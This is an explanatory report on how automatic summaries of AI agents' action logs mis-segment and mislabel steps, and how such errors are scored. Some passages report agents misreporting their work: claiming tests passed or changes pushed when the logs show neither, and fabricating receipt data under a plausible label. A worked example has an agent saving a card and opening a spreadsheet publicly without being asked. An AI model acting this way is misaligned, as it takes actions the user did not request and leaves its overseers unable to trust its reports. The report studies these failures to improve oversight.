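# Errors in automatic step summaries of computer action logs

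## How an action log becomes a list of labelled steps

An automatic step summary is a short list, made by software, of what a person or program did on a computer. The need for these lists has grown with AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a computer for a user by clicking, typing and running commands, sometimes for hours. The agent leaves an action log, a time-ordered record of what it did, and each entry is called an event. A summarising tool cuts the log into groups of events, called steps, and gives each step a label, a short phrase for what the step did or was for. The user then reads a handful of labels instead of hundreds of events.

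The tool can make mistakes both in dividing the log into steps and in labelling them. It can misplace a boundary, the point between two events where one step ends and the next begins. It can also divide the log into too many or too few steps, or merge two separate tasks. It can label a step with what people usually do in such a sequence when the agent did something else. It can also give a harmless-sounding label to a step that contains a payment or a change of permissions. This is probably the worst case for someone checking the agent's work, because nothing in the list prompts them to look further.

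### What the log holds and why few people read it

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event as a screenshot, a low-level operation and a timestamp. The operation means little on its own. In one of the paper's examples, the operation is a click at the coordinates (1900.8, 29.5), and only the screenshots before and after show that it brought an application to the front.

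Logs differ in what they record. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no screenshots, only the actions and their context, such as the active application and the interface element in use. It also points out that the same action can produce very different entries. For example, a blind user with a screen reader may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user points at. For an agent that writes software, the log consists mostly of tool calls, which are named operations such as reading a file or running a command, each with its target.

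Action logs are hard to read because they are long. According to *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (Verma and Counts, 2026), formatting a document can take hundreds of actions over 10 to 15 minutes, and some of those actions are unrelated to the formatting because people click on other features out of curiosity or by mistake.

Makers of agents face the same problem when they design displays. Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and posts as bcherny, defended a more condensed display in a forum discussion in February 2026. He wrote that early versions of the agent ran unattended for less than 30 seconds before going astray, while the version of that time often ran for minutes, hours or days, and that users "don't want to drown in a sea of log output". Several users objected, asking what they were supposed to do with a line such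 as "Read 4 files". One wrote that he checked whether the agent had gone to the right part of the code by seeing which files it chose in the first few seconds. The line was accurate but didn't name the files, so he couldn't use it for that check. The usual compromise is to keep the detail one click away. Anthropic's documentation, for example, describes tool results in Claude Code that stay collapsed until the user clicks on them.

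### Cutting and labelling

An action log doesn't show where one purpose ends and another begins. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants that infer what a user wants, gives an example with five actions: open a map, click the search bar, search for a restaurant, open a ride app, and book a taxi. A model may divide these into two intentions, finding a restaurant and booking a taxi, while a person could just as reasonably see a single intention, going out to dinner.

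Labelling a step adds an inference about the purpose of the action. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues separate this purpose from a low-level description, which records what an action does and what changes as a result (selecting a button closes a dialog box). They observe that the low-level description leaves the purpose open, since ticking a checkbox could be part of filtering products or filling in a form. *Act2Intention* instead describes each action in a fixed format that ends in "to [Purpose]", so a model has to supply a purpose even where the screens show only a click.

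Verma and Counts have a language model first describe the actions in prose and then infer the task from the description. In one case, the true task was to start a list at Walgreens, an American pharmacy chain, and add four personal care products to it. The generated label was "Create a Walgreens shopping list and add personal care and shower essentials items." This label omits the number of products and adds a second category, shower essentials, but most readers would still accept it.

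### A worked example

A user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon and send Ana the March sales figures. The agent produces sixteen events, and the summarising tool shows the user three steps.

| Event | What the agent does | Label the user sees | Step a careful reader would mark | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens hotel site | Find a hotel | Search for a hotel | Hotel |
| 2 | Types "Lyon" | Find a hotel | Search for a hotel | Hotel |
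| 3 | Sets dates | Find a hotel | Search for a hotel | Hotel |
| 4 | Searches | Find a hotel | Search for a hotel | Hotel |
| 5 | Opens a listing | Find a hotel | Search for a hotel | Hotel |
| 6 | Opens sales spreadsheet | Find a hotel | Fetch the March totals | Ana |
| 7 | Copies March totals | Find a hotel | Fetch the March totals | Ana |
| 8 | Returns to the listing | Find a hotel | Book the room | Hotel |
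| 9 | Presses "Reserve" | Complete the booking | Book the room | Hotel |
| 10 | Types guest details | Complete the booking | Book the room | Hotel |
| 11 | Ticks "save card" | Complete the booking | Book the room | Hotel |
| 12 | Presses "Pay" | Complete the booking | Book the room | Hotel |
| 13 | Opens a reply to Ana | Email Ana the figures | Send the totals | Ana |
| 14 | Pastes the totals | Email Ana the figures | Send the totals | Ana |
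| 15 | Sets the spreadsheet to "anyone with the link" | Email Ana the figures | Send the totals | Ana |
| 16 | Sends the message | Email Ana the figures | Send the totals | Ana |

The careful reader cuts after events 5, 7 and 12; the tool cuts after 8 and 12.

- The cut after 8 is a near miss, one event late, because the return to the listing already belongs to the booking.
- The missing cut after 5 is under-segmentation: one step now covers both the hotel search and the fetching of the figures.
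- The two tasks interleave, and the tool has filed events 6 and 7, which serve the message to Ana, under the hotel.
- "Find a hotel" gives those two events a purpose they did not have.
- "Complete the booking" covers event 11, a side effect (a change the task did not call for), in which the agent agreed to let the site keep the user's card.
- "Email Ana the figures" covers event 15, which opened the whole spreadsheet to anyone holding the link, although the totals were already in the message.

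The list contains no over-segmentation. A tool that showed "Enter guest details" and "Pay" as separate steps would add some.

### One pipeline from end to end

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a tool of this kind to compare 48 human workers with four AI agents on 16 work tasks, including analysing data, writing a report and designing a web page. They define a workflow as a series of steps towards a goal. Each step consists of one or more actions and has its own recognisable sub-goal. Their pipeline has four stages.

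The software first cleans the human recordings, in which every keypress and every movement of the scroll wheel is a separate entry. It joins consecutive keypresses into one typed string, joins consecutive scrolls, and turns two clicks within 0.1 seconds into a double click. This shortens the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981.

The software then divides the log by comparing each screenshot with the one before it. It calculates the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the two images at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. When the error is large, such as when the user switches from a browser to a code editor, the software marks a boundary. Because the error measures only changes in appearance, the software also marks a boundary when the user just zooms in on a page.

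Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that can read images, merges neighbouring segments to undo such cuts. Wang and colleagues describe the criterion as consistency of states, tools and goals. For instance, adjusting a column width, bolding a header row and adding borders become one step of formatting a data sheet. The prompt in their appendix uses a much narrower criterion. The model identifies the software in front on each of two screens and answers YES if it is the same.

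That difference matters for the example. If the hotel site, the spreadsheet and the mail run in three separate programs, merging by software alone leaves boundaries after events 5, 7, 12, 14 and 15. These are the careful reader's three cuts plus two more, which happen to make the sharing change its own step. If all three are tabs in one browser, the answer is YES at every point and the sixteen events merge into a single step. The result would be better if, in practice, the model's answers also depended on goals, as the main text describes.

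Naming is the last stage. The model names small groups of actions first, then names larger steps by summarising the names below them, until it has named the whole task. Wang and colleagues found that this order made parent goals more accurate. The method has a drawback that they do not discuss. Where a parent's name draws only on its children's names, an event left out of a low-level label cannot reappear higher up, so if "share spreadsheet and send" becomes "send message", the sharing is lost from every label above it. The finished workflows scored above 80 percent on both of Wang and colleagues' quality checks, which a language model graded.

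Errors at this stage also affect other researchers' measurements. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used the same toolkit to estimate how much work each of 40 software developers had handed to AI. Their score is (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps observed and m is the number the person would have needed without the AI. They state that it assumes steps of consistent size. With n = 6 and m = 10, the score is 0.40. If the tool merges two steps that the developer did unaided, both counts fall by one and the score rises to 0.44 without any change in what the developer did.

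This pipeline assumes that every step is an unbroken run of events, which is known as the contiguity assumption. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also define a segment this way. Under this assumption, a step that contains events 6 and 7 as well as events 13 to 16 must also include the booking between them. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this limitation, and their own system sorts short stretches of activity into tasks that may be scattered across the log.

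### External summaries and self-reports

The summaries described so far come from a separate tool that reads the log. Agents also write their own reports when they finish, which are easy to confuse with the tool's summaries because both are a few lines of generated text about a long run of actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the report from the log by authorship. The agent writes the report, while the software around the agent records each call in the log as it happens.

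They compared the action log with the report in 5,115 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims, each a single checkable statement. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the session's actions. Some claims had no matching action. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run. According to another, changes had been pushed to a remote server, but the log contained no push.

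These findings apply to external summaries only by analogy. A tool that divides a log into steps assigns every event to a step, so it cannot leave out ten of every eleven actions, as a closing message can. However, its label for a step can give no sign that those actions took place. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports leaned towards the agent's plan as the work departed from it, but the tool has no stated plan of its own.

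In practice the two sources sometimes mix. Wang and colleagues had no access to the underlying actions for two of their four agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, so they inferred the actions from the thoughts that the agents displayed on screen. They call the resulting action names best guesses. They also report that the steps their tool derived "often merely restate the user's original instruction". In one case the label described writing a script to extract data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries and exported them to a spreadsheet. They attribute this to agents rarely saying when they depart from an instruction. A summary based on an agent's words will miss any departure that the agent doesn't mention.

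### Three standards for judging a summary

To call a step or a label wrong, one needs something to compare it with, and researchers use three different things.

In human segmentation, people divide the same log into steps, and the tool is scored on how many boundaries it got right, using their division as the reference. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues annotated 30 logs with 2,342 actions, taking about 25 minutes per log. Two researchers worked on three of the logs and refined their written rules until they largely agreed. One of them then annotated the remaining 27, so the reference mostly reflects one trained person's judgment.

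An event's true task membership is the task it served, wherever the event appears in the log. In the example, events 1–5 and 8–12 belong to the hotel task, and events 6–7 and 13–16 belong to the task involving Ana. Researchers can know this for certain when they assemble the log themselves, but logs of ordinary work don't record it. Jiang and colleagues assembled theirs by cutting single-task recordings into two to four pieces each and shuffling together the pieces of up to fifteen recordings.

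Recorded state means the contents of files, databases, settings and accounts before and after the events. Each task that Wang and colleagues set came with a program that checks for correct results at several points. They used these programs to grade the work, not the labels, but similar checks could test a label. A log of clicks contains "presses Pay" whether or not the payment went through. The hotel's booking record and the card statement would show whether the label "Complete the booking" is true.

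A summary can meet one standard and fail the others. If the tool had split the log after events 5, 7 and 12, it would have matched the careful reader's segmentation exactly, but the user would still have had no sign that the spreadsheet was now open to anyone with the link.

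## Misplaced boundaries and how they are scored

A summarising tool divides a log of N events into steps by placing boundaries in some of the N − 1 gaps between events. A boundary error is a gap where the tool's segmentation differs from the reference segmentation. The error is a false positive if only the tool has a boundary there, and a false negative if only the reference does.

The hotel example has sixteen events, with fifteen gaps between them. The reference has boundaries after events 5, 7 and 12, while the tool placed them after events 8 and 12. Under strict scoring, the tool has two false negatives (5 and 7) and one false positive (8), so the single near miss of placing a boundary after 8 instead of 7 is counted as two errors.

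Most measures for comparing segmentations come from research on dividing texts into topics, where the units are sentences or paragraphs. Later measures tried to fix problems in earlier ones, and much of the debate has been about how heavily to penalize a boundary placed slightly late. All of these measures treat the reference segmentation as correct, which is questionable because people disagree about where steps begin. They also require each step to be an unbroken run of events.

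### Exact matches and matches within a tolerance

The simplest approach counts the boundaries that fall in exactly the same gap.

- Precision = matching boundaries / boundaries the tool placed
- Recall = matching boundaries / boundaries in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example only the cut after event 12 matches. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40.

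A tool that marks more boundaries will find more of the true ones but also add more false ones, so raising recall tends to lower precision. F1 combines the two into a single number, but that number is hard to interpret. The more serious problem is that these measures give no credit for near misses. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) compares two imaginary algorithms, one that places both of its boundaries just beside the true ones and another that misses both by a wide margin and places three false ones. Both score zero on precision and recall.

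A simple fix is to accept a boundary within a fixed distance of a reference boundary. With a tolerance of one event, the summary's boundary after event 8 matches the reference boundary after event 7. Precision rises to 1, recall to 2/3 and F1 to 0.80, twice the summary's F1 under exact matching.

The tolerance needs a rule that each reference boundary can be matched only once. Without that rule, a tool that cuts after every event would get credit for eight of its fifteen cuts, although there are only three boundaries to find. Even with the rule, a cut one event late gets full credit, while a cut two events late gets none.

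The right tolerance also depends on how the segments will be used. Pevzner and Hearst note that a boundary a few sentences off can be acceptable when people search documents, while dividing a news broadcast into stories requires accurate placement. For action logs, the tolerance also depends on how the log was cleaned. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, one event in the cleaned log stands for about six entries in the raw log, so a tolerance of "one event" is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which log they counted in.

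### Sliding windows: Pk and WindowDiff

Pk, which Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty developed in the late 1990s, gives partial credit without a fixed cut-off. It compares pairs of events instead of boundaries. For every two events k places apart in the log, it checks whether they belong to the same step in the reference and whether they do in the tool's version. If the answers differ, it counts an error.

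- Pk = pairs on which the two segmentations disagree / (N − k)

The distance k is half the average length of a reference step. In the example, the reference steps contain 5, 2, 5 and 4 events, an average of 4, so k is 2 and there are 14 pairs. The segmentations disagree on four pairs of events, (4, 6), (5, 7), (6, 8) and (8, 10). The missing cut after event 5 causes the first two disagreements, and the late cut causes the other two. Pk is 4/14, or 0.29. Pk measures error, so 0 is the best score.

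Pevzner and Hearst found several faults in Pk. A missed boundary adds k errors when the steps around it are of ordinary length, while a spurious one adds about half that on average, because it adds fewer the closer it is to a true boundary. Pk penalizes errors in short steps less, or not at all. It penalizes a spurious boundary a small distance from a correctly placed one half as much as a single boundary displaced by the same distance, even though the tool that displaced the boundary found the right number of steps. Pk also checks only whether two events are separated, so it ignores how many boundaries lie between them.

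Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries inside the same window and records an error whenever the count differs between the two segmentations.

- WindowDiff = windows in which the boundary counts differ / (N − k)

For the tool's summary in the example, WindowDiff is also 4/14, from the same four windows. However, Pk can fail to penalize over-segmentation of short steps. Suppose a tool instead finds all three reference boundaries and adds a fourth after event 6. The short step "Fetch the March totals" now appears as two steps, one for opening the spreadsheet and one for copying the figures. The two segmentations still agree on whether each pair of events two places apart is separated, so Pk is 0, a perfect score. WindowDiff is 2/14, because two windows each contain two of the tool's boundaries but only one of the reference's.

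Pevzner and Hearst tested Pk and WindowDiff on simulated data, with references of 1,000 segments averaging 25 units each. When they deleted each boundary with probability 0.5, Pk averaged 0.245. When they instead gave each segment a spurious boundary with probability 0.5, Pk averaged 0.128, and it fell to 0.107 when segment lengths varied more widely. WindowDiff stayed between 0.236 and 0.245 in all conditions, so it treats the two kinds of error more evenly.

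It has other weaknesses, and several of them show up in a log as small as the example.

The partial credit for near misses disappears when steps are short, as it does in any log whose steps average about four events. With k at 2, the late cut counts as an error in two windows, the same number as the missing cut. Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, shows the same effect on eleven lines of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan", where a missed boundary, a boundary one line off and a spurious boundary all produce the same WindowDiff score.

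WindowDiff also favours tools that cut rarely. In the example, a tool that makes no cuts scores 6/14, or 0.43, while a tool that cuts after every event scores 14/14, the worst possible, even though both summaries are useless. The score can also reach its maximum too early. In a test from *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012), which used a text of 100 units and a window of 25, WindowDiff reached its maximum after seven spurious boundaries, so further ones made no difference.

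Errors at the ends of a log count less because fewer windows cover them. A spurious cut just before event 16 counts in one window, while the same mistake in the middle counts in two. This is a problem for action logs because the last event often sends or submits something. Researchers can correct this by padding both ends of the log.

Finally, the score depends on which segmentation is the reference, since k comes from the reference alone. If the tool's three steps become the reference, k rounds to 3 and the score changes from 4/14 to 4/13. The difference is small here, but this dependence makes WindowDiff a poor choice for comparing two people's segmentations when neither is the standard.

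### Counting the edits

Fournier and Inkpen's segmentation similarity (S) replaces the window with a count of the edits needed to turn one segmentation into the other. Adding or removing a boundary counts as one edit. So does moving a boundary to a neighbouring gap, which exact matching would count as two errors.

- S = 1 − edits / (N − 1)

The example needs two edits, adding a boundary after 5 and moving one from 8 to 7, so S is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. The measure is symmetric, so neither segmentation has to be treated as the correct one. Every spurious boundary lowers the score by the same amount.

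S runs high because its denominator counts every gap between events, and most gaps in any log have no boundary in either segmentation. A tool that makes no cuts scores 0.80 in the example, and it would score 0.98 on a log of 1,000 events with 20 reference boundaries. Fournier and Inkpen had presented this scaling as an advantage, arguing that an extra boundary is a less serious error in a very long segment than in a very short one. A year later, Fournier called the values "cosmetically high" and proposed a replacement.

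The replacement, boundary similarity or B, ignores the empty gaps. It first pairs up the boundaries in the two segmentations. A match earns a credit of 1, a boundary with no partner earns 0, and a near miss earns something in between. B is the average credit. With M matches, T near misses and A boundaries without a partner, the formula for logs with one kind of boundary is:

- B = 1 − (A + total near-miss penalty) / (A + T + M)

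The penalty for a near miss is the distance between its two boundaries divided by n_t, which sets how far apart they may be. At the usual setting of 2, only boundaries in neighbouring gaps count as near misses, and the penalty is 1/2. Fournier's printed equation divides by n_t − 1, which at that setting would give a near miss no credit. But his text describes division by n_t, which also fits his worked example, where one match and one near miss score 0.75.

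The hotel example has one match (12), one near miss (7 and 8) and one boundary with no counterpart (5). Their credits are 1, 1/2 and 0, so B is 0.50. The printed equation would give 0.33.

B also has a cut-off. If a tool finds the boundaries after 5 and 12 and places the third after 8, it scores 0.83. If it places the third after 9, that boundary no longer pairs with the one after 7, so both count as full errors and the score drops to 0.50. Raising n_t reduces the drop, but the researcher must then decide how far apart two boundaries can be and still count as the same one. Fournier describes his scaling of near misses as an arbitrary choice.

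The table compares these measures on four ways of dividing the same sixteen events. Lower values are better for Pk and WindowDiff, which measure error, and higher values are better for the others.

| Cuts after events | Exact F1 | F1, tolerance of 1 | Pk | WindowDiff | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 (the tool's summary) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 5, 6, 7, 12 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
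| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Every event | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A tool that scored 0.87 could therefore have produced a fairly poor summary. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that segmentation scores have no standard scale for interpretation and depend heavily on the task and on the tolerance for partial matches. James recommends relative comparisons, which in practice means scoring a second tool, a random segmentation and a second human on the same logs with the same settings.

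The ranking of tools can depend on the measure used to score them. Fournier scored three automatic text segmenters on *The Moonstone*, a nineteenth-century novel, along with a random segmenter and a human one. All three automatic segmenters scored between the random and human ones on WindowDiff and S, but two of them scored below the random one on B.

To find out why, he calculated versions of precision and recall that give partial credit for near misses. One of the two algorithms, APS, had a precision of 0.68, about the same as the human's 0.69, but its recall was only 0.34, against 0.47 for the random segmenter. APS placed few boundaries, and most were good. Its developers had tuned it with WindowDiff, which rewards that behaviour.

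Someone who wants a few dependable boundaries might well prefer APS, so its score on B doesn't establish that it is worse than chance. But a developer who tunes an action summariser on WindowDiff should expect the same drift towards long steps that cover several things. For a user checking an agent's work, steps that are too long are probably worse than steps that are too short.

This is a reason to report precision and recall separately. segeval's *Developer Interface* recommends B when there is no reference and the partial-credit versions of precision and recall when there is one. It documents a software package that computes all the measures in the table except the tolerant F1. The tool's summary has a partial-credit precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.60, because it has no spurious boundaries but misses at least one. Text Technology Lab's *Evaluation & Metrics*, written for a toolkit that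 segments traces, suggests B or a softened F1 as the main score. It adds two diagnostics, the average displacement of boundaries and a signed figure that shows whether the tool places too many or too few.

### Scoring whole steps

Researchers who divide videos of human activity into actions, such as the stages of preparing a salad, usually score the labelled segments, either alone or together with the boundaries. Two of their measures can also be used for action logs.

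The segmental edit score uses only the order of the labels. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the tool's list of labels into the reference list, and divides that count by the length of the longer list.

- Edit score = 100 × (1 − label edits / length of the longer list)

The reference list in the example is search, fetch, book, send. If "Find a hotel" counts as search, "Complete the booking" as book and "Email Ana the figures" as send, the tool's list is search, book, send. One of the four labels is missing, so the score is 75. The measure detects over-segmentation well because every extra step lengthens the list, but it doesn't measure where steps begin and end. If the tool had started "Complete the booking" at event 3, the score would still be 75.

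F1 at an overlap threshold takes the position of steps into account. It compares each of the tool's steps with the reference step that has the same label, dividing the number of events they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

- Overlap = events in both steps / events in at least one of them

A step counts as correct if its overlap with a reference step reaches the threshold, often 0.5, and each reference step can match only one of the tool's steps. The tool's "Find a hotel" (events 1 to 8) shares five events with the reference search (1 to 5), an overlap of 5/8. The booking steps overlap by 4/5 and the sending steps completely. At a threshold of 0.5, all three of the tool's steps are correct, but the reference's fetching step has no match. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. At a threshold of 0.75, the hotel search no longer counts as correct, and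 F1 falls to 0.57.

This measure penalizes the same shift more heavily in short steps than in long ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a five-event step shifted by one event passes with an overlap of 4/6, while a two-event step shifted by one event fails with an overlap of 1/3.

Both measures also depend on matching labels. Video datasets normally have a fixed list of actions, so two labels are either the same or different. Action summaries use free text, so someone has to decide whether "Complete the booking" means the same as "Book the room". An error in that decision changes the score even if every boundary is right.

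### Two summaries with the same score

None of these formulas depends on what an event does. Two new summaries of the hotel log each use the careful reader's four labels in the right order but have one boundary in the wrong place.

The first summary has boundaries after events 5, 8 and 12. Event 8, the return to the hotel listing, is therefore under "Fetch the March totals" instead of "Book the room". It only brings a page back into view and changes nothing, much like a scroll.

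The second summary places boundaries after events 5, 7 and 11, so event 12, the payment, falls under "Send the totals" instead of "Book the room". A user who opens "Book the room" to see what the agent paid will find guest details and a ticked box but no payment, and the label "Send the totals" gives them no reason to look for one there.

| Measure | Scroll-like event moved | Payment moved |
|---|---|---|
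| Exact F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1, tolerance of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pk (error) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WindowDiff (error) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| S | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Edit score | 100 | 100 |
| F1 at overlap 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 at overlap 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The two summaries' scores differ only in the last row, where the summary with the harmless error wrongly scores lower than the one that misplaces the payment. The harmless error falls in a two-event step, so one extra event reduces the overlap to 2/3. The payment moves between two longer steps, where a single event changes the overlap less. Both summaries get perfect scores in three other rows.

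The tolerance for near misses makes this worse. It exists because people often agree that there is a boundary but not on its exact position, and in running text a sentence on the wrong side of a topic change rarely matters. In an action log, the events next to a boundary are often the ones that finish something, such as pressing "Pay", submitting a form or sending a message. An error of one event can matter most there, but the measure still tolerates it.

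One could instead weight each event by its consequences. Match each of the tool's steps to a reference step, call an event misfiled if it falls outside the matching step, and calculate:

- Weighted error = total weight of misfiled events / total weight of all events

This is an illustration, not an established measure. The weights are new, but counting misfiled units has a precedent: Fournier and Inkpen describe an earlier proposal to count the words that a segment wrongly loses or gains.

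If each ordinary event has a weight of 1 and each of the four consequential events has a weight of 10, the total weight is 52. The consequential events are saving the card (11), paying (12), sharing the spreadsheet with anyone who has the link (15) and sending the message (16). Putting the scroll-like event in the wrong step gives an error of 1/52, or 0.02, while putting the payment in the wrong step gives 10/52, or 0.19. The tool's original summary put events 6, 7 and 8, all ordinary, in the wrong step, so its error is 3/52, or 0.06. With these weights, it ranks ahead of the summary that misplaced the payment, although it does worse on every measure in the table above.

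One objection is that the weights are themselves a judgement. The original summary misfiles three ordinary events and the other misfiles one payment, so the ranking depends on whether a payment weighs more than 3, and choosing a weight of 10 decides the result in advance. One set of weights also wouldn't suit every log. A two-euro payment matters less than a payment for a week in a hotel, and opening a spreadsheet to the public is harmless if it was already public.

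Weighted scores depend on a judgement about how much each action matters, but so do the ordinary measures. An unweighted count gives a payment and a scroll the same weight, which is harder to defend. With explicit weights, others can dispute the assumption, and a researcher can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

Weighting boundary errors also doesn't detect omissions in labels. If a summary has the same boundaries as the reference, its weighted error is zero even if its labels leave out the sharing change.

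A more modest option is to keep an ordinary boundary score and report beside it the number of consequential actions that were put in the wrong step. For the two summaries above, the counts would be zero and one. This avoids having to decide how much more weight a payment should get than a scroll. Someone still has to list the consequential actions and decide, for instance, whether ticking "save card" is one.

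## Why people disagree about where a step begins and ends

Boundary scores depend on the reference segmentation, and two people seldom divide the same log in the same way. In the hotel example, the careful reader cuts after events 5, 7 and 12. A second, equally careful reader might also cut after event 11 because they see paying as a separate step. Using the second reader's cuts as the reference lowers the tool's exact F1 from 0.40 to 0.33 for the same output.

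### Kappa and rare boundaries

The two readers make the same decision in 14 of the 15 gaps, a raw agreement of 0.93. This overstates how well they agree, because most gaps have no boundary, and two people who placed boundaries at random would also agree about most of them. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure, corrects for this chance agreement.

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

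Chance agreement depends on how often each reader marks a boundary. The first reader marks 3 of the 15 gaps and the second marks 4. If both had placed their marks at random, they would both mark a given gap with probability 3/15 × 4/15, and both leave it empty with probability 12/15 × 11/15. These add up to 0.64, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.81. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

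Kappa can change a lot when boundaries are rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. In both cases in the table below, two people disagree about six of 100 gaps.

| | Boundaries common | Boundaries rare |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps each person marks | 50 | 5 |
| Gaps both mark | 47 | 2 |
| Gaps only one marks | 6 | 6 |
| Gaps neither marks | 47 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |
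| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| F1, one person as reference | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how readers interpret scans of artificial joints, gives the general formula. For two people and a yes-or-no decision, it reduces to:

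- Chance agreement in AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of gaps that the two people mark

When boundaries are rare, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can be 0.095 while kappa's is 0.905. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

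AC1 is not clearly the better choice for segmentation. In the rare case, the two people marked eight different gaps between them and agreed on only two, which a kappa of 0.37 describes better than an AC1 of 0.93. AC1 gives credit for gaps that both people left unmarked, the same weakness that inflated Fournier and Inkpen's S. Unlike agreement that a patient is healthy, agreement that no step ends halfway through typing "Lyon" is not useful information.

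The more serious problem with kappa is its instability. If the two people in the rare case had agreed on three boundaries instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. A sensible report would therefore include the raw counts and the pairwise F1, which James describes for marked spans of text. Pairwise F1 scores one person's marks against the other's and ignores the gaps that neither person marked.

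### Two coders and a Photoshop log

In *Data-driven Multi-level Segmentation of Image Editing Logs*, Liu, Liu and Munzner (2020) recorded 13 expert Photoshop users making posters, retouching portraits and creating special effects. The 16 sessions averaged 33 minutes and produced 5,718 events. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to build a "smart undo" to reverse a group of related actions at once, so they needed to know which events belonged together. The experts thought aloud while they worked, and the coders used the video recordings along with the log.

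Two coders independently marked the first event of every lowest-level step in two sessions with 351 events in total. They disagreed about 14 events, and kappa was 0.77. Eleven of the 14 disagreements were about how finely to divide the events into steps. For example, one coder treated events 23 to 44 as a single step, while the other started a new step at event 40.

Raw agreement was therefore 0.96. Together with the kappa, this implies that the coders marked about 34 events each on average and agreed on about 27 of them. AC1 would be about 0.95 and the pairwise F1 about 0.79. The F1, which is the easiest to interpret, means that the other coder also marked roughly four in five of one coder's boundaries.

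Some boundaries have no exact position. Liu and colleagues noticed that before moving on, users often switched image layers on and off to check the result, or made small adjustments to different parts while they thought about what to do next. These events could belong to the step before or the step after, or the whole stretch could count as the boundary.

For higher-level steps, such as "add text" in the making of a poster, Liu and colleagues used no reference and judged their results only by inspection. They explain this decision inconsistently. In one place they write that the coders agreed little on these larger steps, and in another that they chose not to compare them because disputes about how finely to divide the work already suggested that the differences would be large. People may well disagree more about large steps than small ones, but Liu and colleagues give no agreement figure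 to show by how much.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues reached a similar kappa of 0.79 for MAP, their scheme for labelling computer use at several levels, but the two figures measure different things. The MAP figure covers 1,245 labels, five for each of 249 actions, including which interface element the user acted on and what changed as a result. It doesn't show how well the two annotators agreed on boundaries alone.

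The MAP annotators refined their rules until they largely agreed, so their kappa measures how well two people can learn to apply the same rules. The Photoshop kappa is closer to how much two people agree with less guidance, but Liu and colleagues describe their labels as the authors' own judgements, so the coders probably shared some assumptions from the start.

Rules can't settle every case. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out that when a user opens the "Save As" dialog and then changes the file's format, opening the dialog could belong to the preceding step of opening the file or to the following step of converting it. A codebook can include a rule for this case, but a different codebook could reasonably have the opposite rule.

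The samples are also too small for the difference between 0.77 and 0.79 to mean much. A rough 95% interval for the Photoshop kappa is 0.65 to 0.89. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the 351 events as independent when they come from only two sessions.

### What people agree on when they watch everyday activity

Psychologists have studied the same question with films since the 1960s. They use "event" for what this report calls a step. In the standard method, which Darren Newtson introduced in 1973, viewers press a button whenever one meaningful action ends and a different one begins. The experimenter tells them there is no right or wrong way to do it.

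An earlier experiment by Dickman (1963) was more like dividing an action log. According to Newtson (1977), in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, Dickman's subjects watched a film and then received an ordered stack of cards, each describing one very small action from it. They divided the stack into groups that each represented one "happening". At half of the possible division points, they agreed more than chance would predict on whether to divide the stack. Dickman found it paradoxical that agreement was high at some points while choices varied widely at others. A closer look showed that people were using units of different sizes within the same hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

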